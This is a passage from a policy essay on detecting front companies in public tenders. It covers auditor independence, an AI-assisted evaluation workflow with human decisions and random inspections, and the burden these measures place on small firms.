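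A random draw does little good if the inspected firm can influence the result. In a field experiment in Gujarat, India, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that auditors misreported emissions when industrial plants chose and paid them. Independent auditors reported more accurately, and the plants they audited cut their pollution. According to 3ie, which supported the research, the regulator changed its rules in January 2015 to assign auditors at random and double-check their work. This evidence comes from pollution control, but South Africa's empowerment certificates have a similar weakness, since some verification agencies sold false certificates to the firms they were supposed to check.

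### A workflow for an AI evaluator

Several of these measures can be combined with an AI evaluator. Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence on public contracts, and the evidence varies from step to step.

| Step | What happens | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Marking with evidence | A model marks each criterion and cites the passage or record behind the mark | Researchers have tested models' marks on grant applications and chatbot answers; cited marks in tenders are a proposal |
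| Calculation | Ordinary code applies the statutory formula | Tests on chatbot answers support it |
| Sensitivity test | Software changes doubtful marks and removes documents one at a time | Proposal |
| Human decision | Officials mark the main criteria before they see the model's marks, then decide | Usual practice without AI; no test in AI-assisted tenders |
| Inspection and feedback | Inspectors check some winners, and the results affect later tenders | Field tests on pollution and tax fraud; feedback into tender scoring is a proposal |

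When an AI evaluator cites the passage that earned a mark, an official can see at once whether the bid contains the promise. Code can check that the quoted words appear in the bid, but not that they justify the mark. The evidence can also come from outside the bid if the tender allows it. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches Swiss company records through a fixed set of tools. The agent's database connects a person to a company only through a recorded event, such as a published change of director, so an official could trace each connection to a source.

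**Sensitivity.** If the software removes C's certificate, worth 18 points, from the 80/20 calculation, B wins instead of C. In a close tender, many small changes could alter the result, so the software should list the largest dependencies first. Officials could ask C for payroll and bank records from earlier contracts before making the award. Neither a new front company nor a new honest firm would have such records. The buyer might still have to award the contract to C, but it could hold back payments and inspect the work.

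To be fair, a buyer that adjusts marks after inspections should use each firm's own verified record and treat newcomers neutrally, rather than simply lower everyone's marks. It would have to publish this rule before the tender. Suppose audits show that firms filled only 60% of the trainee places they promised, and the buyer therefore gives every promise only 60% of its points. B's 12 points become 7.2 and A's 4 become 2.4. With C out of the contest, A now beats B by 82.4 to 80.8 because other firms broke their promises.

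The buyer also needs to keep random inspections separate from those a model suggests. Suppose inspectors find 15 fronts among the 30 firms a model ranked as most suspicious, and one among 10 firms drawn at random. Only the random sample gives an estimate of how common fronts are among the remaining firms, and with ten inspections that estimate is very rough. Random inspections can also reveal a type of front that the model has never flagged.

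### The cost to small honest firms

Most of these measures cost honest firms money, and the burden is proportionally larger for small firms. If an inspection costs 50,000 in staff time and accountants' fees, that is 0.5% of a 10 million contract but 10% of a 500,000 one. A buyer could pay these costs itself, or ask only for records that firms already keep for tax.

Random selection also spares most firms. If the SBA had demanded records from a random 20% of the 4,300 firms in the 8(a) programme, 3,440 would not have had to send any. The SBA would have examined fewer fronts, but it would have had more time to read each file and could have announced a similar draw for every later year.

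Holding back payments can hurt firms that are short of credit, and many preference programmes exist to help such firms. In the trainee example, the buyer would hold back 1.5 million of B's 10.8 million. If B had to borrow that sum for two years at 10% simple interest, it would pay 300,000 in interest and presumably raise its bid. Releasing the money in equal steps over the two years would roughly halve the interest. Some trainees will leave through no fault of the firm, so the contract should let the firm replace them without losing the payment.

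A buyer can offset part of the burden by making bidding easier. Open Contracting Partnership's *Using AI to predict tenders suitable for micro, small and medium-sized enterprises* (2026) describes a model in Paraguay that flags tenders likely to suit small firms and lists them on a dedicated website. It classifies about 72% of tenders correctly, and small firms' participation is rising, though the rise may have other causes. A mistake here does little harm compared with a false fraud alert, because a firm can ignore an unsuitable tender.
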